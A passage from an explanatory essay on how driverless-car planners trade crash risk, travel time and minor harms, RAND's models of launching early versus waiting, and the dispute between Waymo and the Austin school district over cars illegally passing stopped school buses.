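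The researchers note that for safety-critical effects, avoiding harm may have to rank first. Nearly every trip carries some risk, though, so a planner that minimised harm first might never let the vehicle leave the depot. The mathematics allows more than two objectives, each with its own slack, so a designer could put crash risk first with a very small slack, then travel time with a larger one, and then splashes. But the first slack would be the extra crash risk the company accepts, and somebody would have to choose and defend it.

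Keeping crash risk separate from travel time is important even when the side effect is as minor as splashing a pedestrian. If the first objective combines the two in a single score, the planner can use the slack to accept either a longer trip or a higher crash risk. A car could then swerve towards oncoming traffic to avoid splashing a pedestrian and still be within its slack.

Timing is another difficulty because the learning method needs a penalty for each action in each state, and the penalties have to add up to the total harm. A car that blocks a street for ten seconds may do no harm, while blocking it for ten minutes may delay an ambulance. The harm depends on the whole sequence of actions, and it may be reported days later. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that this kind of feedback can't teach their planner about harms that don't divide neatly between actions, though environment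 shaping can still help.

There would also be little feedback to learn from. Waymo linked only 12 citations to its school bus defect. An engineer can learn a lot from 12 videos, but a statistical model that has to generalise to other streets, buses and weather needs far more examples. Most of the examples would come from Austin, where the buses have cameras. Elsewhere, a planner would count unreported violations as acceptable if it assumes this of every uninterrupted action, as in learning from corrections.

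Slack has an advantage over a weighted sum when pedestrians underreport splashes. Suppose they report only one splash in 100, and the planner treats the rest as harmless. In the worked example, the learned penalties fall from 5, 1 and 0 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0. A weighted sum with *w* = 1 made the car slow down under the original penalties, but makes it drive fast under the reduced ones. With a slack of one minute, the car still slows down, because the slack method chooses the permitted plan with the lowest penalty, however small the penalties are.

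That advantage disappears when some people report more than others. If the detour passes homes whose residents report every passing robotaxi, while the people beside the puddle don't know whom to call, the detour can get the highest penalty of the three. The car would then learn to avoid the people who complain, and would never take the detour, whatever the slack.

Saisubramanian and colleagues ran all their driving tests in simulation. Two of Waymo's practices resemble their methods. Its training on improved versions of bad drives is similar to learning from corrections, and its school bus remedy re-ranked two aims, as a designer could in a lexicographic planner. But neither example shows that a deployed car learns a separate side-effect penalty or plans within a slack. The recall filings describe the remedies in a few sentences without formulas, so we can't tell from them whether any company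 uses these methods.

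## Is it acceptable to discover harms on public roads?

A planner that learns from complaints about splashes will splash some people before it learns to avoid it. Many of the repairs in recall filings also began with an incident on a public road, where the people nearby had never agreed to take part in a test. Supporters of early launch accept this because human drivers kill so many people. Critics object to this lack of consent and argue that companies could have found some of the harms without putting the public at risk.

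### The case for launching early

About 100 people a day die on American roads. NHTSA estimated 27,365 deaths in the first nine months of 2025, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026). If driverless cars are safer than people, as Waymo's injury figures suggest, then delaying them also harms people, though nobody can identify which people. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, said in 2016, "If we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time."

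Some harms also appear only when many cars are in operation. A test with a handful of cars would not have revealed the honking in the parking lot or the backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut. Once a company finds a fault, it can correct thousands of cars within weeks, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considers allowing some use of cars that are slightly less safe than human drivers. Crashes would increase at first, but driving these cars early might help developers improve them quickly enough to save more lives overall.

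### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a simple model for testing this argument. It estimates yearly deaths with and without driverless cars, based on the user's assumptions about how fast driverless cars spread, how safe they are at launch and later, whether older ones can receive upgrades, and how travel and the safety of ordinary cars change.

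RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) models 500 scenarios and describes two in detail. In one, consumers can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and drive 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040, drive 80 per cent of all miles after 30 years, and save 580,000 lives.

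In *The Enemy of Good*, the same researchers compared a launch at 10 per cent safer with waiting for 75 or 90 per cent. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term, and in some cases it cost more than half a million. Over 15 years, the early launch did better in nearly all conditions rather than all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. (Kalra's spouse ran a robotics company that developed autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

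A rough calculation shows where these results come from. The lives saved in a year are roughly

deaths without driverless cars × their share of miles × the reduction in deaths per mile.

The table shows RAND's two scenarios and three variations, assuming that deaths would otherwise stay at 37,000 a year and that adoption and safety both increase linearly. Cars launched in 2020 take 40 years to reach 80 per cent of miles driven and become 90 per cent safer by 2035. Those launched in other years take 30 years to reach the same share.

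| Plan | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer than human drivers | 777,000 |
| Launch in 2020 at 10% more dangerous | 771,000 |
| Launch in 2025 at 90% safer | 799,000 |
| Launch in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Launch in 2020, withdraw in 2025 after a scandal, return in 2045 at 90% safer | 280,000 |

RAND's totals are higher, presumably because its scenarios include growth in travel, but the ratio between its two launches is almost the same. Safety on the first day hardly affects the total, because most of the benefit comes decades later, when the cars are common. Only about 7 per cent of the lives saved in the first plan are saved in the first 15 years. If the cars start out 10 per cent more dangerous, about 28 extra people die before the cars become safer than human drivers.

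The table also shows that a five-year wait leads to no extra deaths if engineers can make the cars far safer without a large fleet and buyers then adopt them faster. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges this possibility but calls the conditions implausible. Launching early is worse than waiting if a scandal then takes the cars off the road for 20 years. Kalra thought that a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right time to launch was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

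### What has happened since

Experience supports some of these assumptions. Companies upgrade whole fleets within weeks, and Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The worry about backlash was also reasonable. Cruise lost its California permit after one collision and its handling of the aftermath, and China stopped issuing robotaxi licences after the stoppage in Wuhan.

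The assumption about learning has held up less well. NHTSA's figures imply that Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. At four million miles a week, Waymo's share is roughly one mile in 16,000. It reached its low injury rate with a fleet of that size, so a large improvement evidently didn't require millions of cars. This doesn't vindicate waiting, since Waymo still needed driverless miles on public streets. It does support a small launch over a fast one. (That rate covers injuries, whereas RAND's model counted deaths.)

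More miles don't always make the software better, either. Waymo's fleet had already driven 100 million miles when an August 2025 update made the cars prone to dangerous behavior around school buses.

Ordinary driving can also become safer without self-driving cars. Deaths in those nine months of 2025 were 6.4 per cent lower than a year earlier, and robotaxis drove too little to explain the drop. Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that promises of lives saved by self-driving cars have drawn attention away from other ways to make roads safer. A fair estimate of the harm from delaying driverless cars would also compare them with those alternatives.

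### Who bears the risk?

The better objection to discovering harms on public roads is that companies may not use a benefit to some people to excuse a risk they could remove for others. Lack of consent is a weaker objection. Unlike a Waymo passenger, a child at a bus stop doesn't choose to be near the car, but nobody asks that child's permission for human drivers either, so a rule requiring every pedestrian's consent would abolish driving.

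In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight and yearly deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. Hardly anyone would accept this, although it saves 30,000 lives a year. Koopman concludes that reducing total deaths is necessary but not sufficient for driverless cars to be safe enough.

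He calls such concentrations of harm "risk hot spots", and includes blocking fire engines and entering construction zones even if nobody gets hurt. A company should therefore meet several separate limits. For example, its cars should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and should not break traffic law without justification. Doing very well on one limit can't make up for failing another. Engineers make a similar choice in a car's planner when they decide whether to include a harm in a weighted sum or set a fixed limit on it.

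Koopman doesn't demand perfection. He says that once a company meets all the limits, nobody should hold the cars back for further improvement.

It is hard to decide what counts as a group. Pedestrians as a whole appear to be safer, based on Waymo's figures, but road workers on closed freeway lanes may not be. If the groups are small enough, almost any new technology will be worse for one of them, and a strict rule would block it. A commenter on Koopman's article about the school buses took the opposing view, that doing worse in a few rare situations may be acceptable if the cars prevent many deaths overall.

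Whether this is acceptable also depends on where the cars drive. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. It is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so the number doesn't show that the cars drive worse there. But a blocked ambulance is more likely to matter there, and a company could choose to start elsewhere.

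### Harms that nobody had to discover

Verstegen and colleagues call it "irresponsible" to wait for errors and then learn from them. They accept that companies need software updates but want them to also explore possible consequences before launch. For example, designers would imagine future situations, act some of them out with people and a prototype, and use the results to revise their plans. The researchers admit that this can't predict particular incidents, and nobody has yet tested how well it works for self-driving cars.

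Their objection is strongest for harms people already knew about. Every American state has laws about stopped school buses, and a company can rent a bus and test how its cars respond to the lights and stop arm on a closed course. Waymo collected data on the Austin district's buses in December 2025, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). It could have asked to do this before its cars shared the roads with them. The argument that some flaws appear only at scale is much more convincing for the honking cars than for the buses, although the fault in the August update may have been hard to predict.

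### Austin asks Waymo to stop

In a letter on 20 November 2025, the Austin school district's lawyers told Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours and to confirm by the end of the day that it would do so (Austin ISD, 2025). The district wanted the pause to last until Waymo had made more thorough updates and could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law.

Futurism's *Straight Bussin* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "respectfully declined" the district's request. When Reuters asked why, Waymo didn't answer, but said it had quickly updated its software and would continue to improve it (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses*, 2025). The district repeated its request in January, after 23 violations, and said it was still exploring its legal options, Education Week reported.

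Waymo could have argued publicly that suspending its service during bus hours would cause more injuries than it prevented, but it didn't. Its published figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers. If its Austin cars drove 50,000 miles a week during bus hours (an invented number), and human drivers would otherwise have driven those miles, the service would prevent one injury crash about every six and a half weeks. In that time, at the district's rate of 1.5 violations a week, the cars would illegally pass about ten buses. A suspension would therefore cause more injuries than it prevented if fewer than one in ten of those passes injured a child.

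That is a serious reason to hesitate, but it counts a child's death the same as a sprained wrist. If the likely injury is a death, and a death counts as much as 100 ordinary injuries, the break-even point is one pass in a thousand, though nobody knows the real figure.

The calculation also assumes that Waymo could only continue or stop. The safety drivers that Koopman suggested would have kept the service running and reduced the danger to the children. Waymo would have had to pay them, but that cost is a much weaker reason for exposing children to a known fault than having to stop the service.

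The district also overreached, because no company can guarantee that its cars will never break a law, just as no school can guarantee that its bus drivers never will. A demand to keep violations below a specified low rate over an agreed number of encounters would have been harder to refuse.

Waymo does suspend service when it judges the risk high enough. After its cars drove into floodwater in 2026, it stopped all service in Texas, including Austin, according to FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*. That pause was wider than the one the school district had requested, though Waymo may have expected it to be short.

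### Positions between launching and waiting

One compromise is a staged launch with stopping rules that the company publishes in advance. It might promise to keep its cars away from school buses in any city where they illegally pass three within 30 days. At Austin's average rate, the cars would have reached that limit in about two weeks. A fixed number is easy for outsiders to check, but a large fleet could reach it even if each car drove well. A rate per encounter is fairer, but it depends on data that may be available only to the company. Koopman also asks whether people outside the company should help decide whether to stop.

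California has instead suspended service only on the affected type of road. On 11 November 2026, its motor vehicle department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets. The restriction stays until the company shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

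Waymo now has to convince the state before its cars can return, which is an important change because Waymo itself chose when to end its earlier freeway pause. Koopman approved of the ban and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

Such a ban still needs a standard of proof, and the state's announced condition doesn't include a number. Waymo is testing on freeways with employees behind the wheel, and it could deliberately send these cars past planned closures and count every intervention as a failure. It would need about 300 closures without an intervention to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

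Independent review could help to set a minimum standard for cars on public roads. Koopman proposes federal tests for behaviour around school buses, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He concedes that passing wouldn't prove a car safe, but argues that the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and make recalls easier to justify. Review achieves less when the reviewer can't enforce its recommendations. Koopman says that NHTSA and its parent department responded to six recommendations on vehicle automation from the NTSB, which rated their responses unacceptable.

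Compensation suits minor harms best. A company could pay for a soaked coat or a delayed bus without a long argument about fault, and having to pay would give it a reason to prevent similar harms. Compensation works poorly for illegally passing school buses, because a company could treat the payment as a fee for continuing. It also doesn't help a child who narrowly escapes injury and never learns that the car was at fault.

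### Facts and authority

Waymo and its critics disagreed partly about factual questions that could be settled, such as whether the cars pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do and whether the update worked. A record of Waymo's tests would also show whether the company could have found the fault earlier.

But those facts would not end the dispute. If the cars do better than human drivers, the district could still say that the company knew of a repeated, avoidable danger to children and had safety drivers available. If they do worse, a supporter of early launch could still argue that Waymo prevents more injuries across Austin than it risks causing at the bus stops. The two sides would still disagree about whether a benefit to the whole city entitles a company to impose a risk on these children, and about who may decide that.

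In Austin, it was up to Waymo whether to stop operating. The school district had video evidence, its own police force, and lawyers, but it could only ask Waymo to stop. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would stop but didn't order it to (Topka, 2025). San Francisco likewise has to ask the state to act when self-driving cars block its fire engines.

Giving every city and school district a veto also has risks. A council might ban the cars to protect taxi drivers, or after one frightening video, and residents could lose a service that prevents injuries. A state agency can gather more evidence and treat companies consistently, but it sees less of what happens at local bus stops and may take months to act. A narrower local power could avoid some of these problems. For instance, a school district with video of repeated violations could order a company to put safety drivers in its cars during bus hours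 for 30 days, while the state examined the evidence and decided whether to extend the order.
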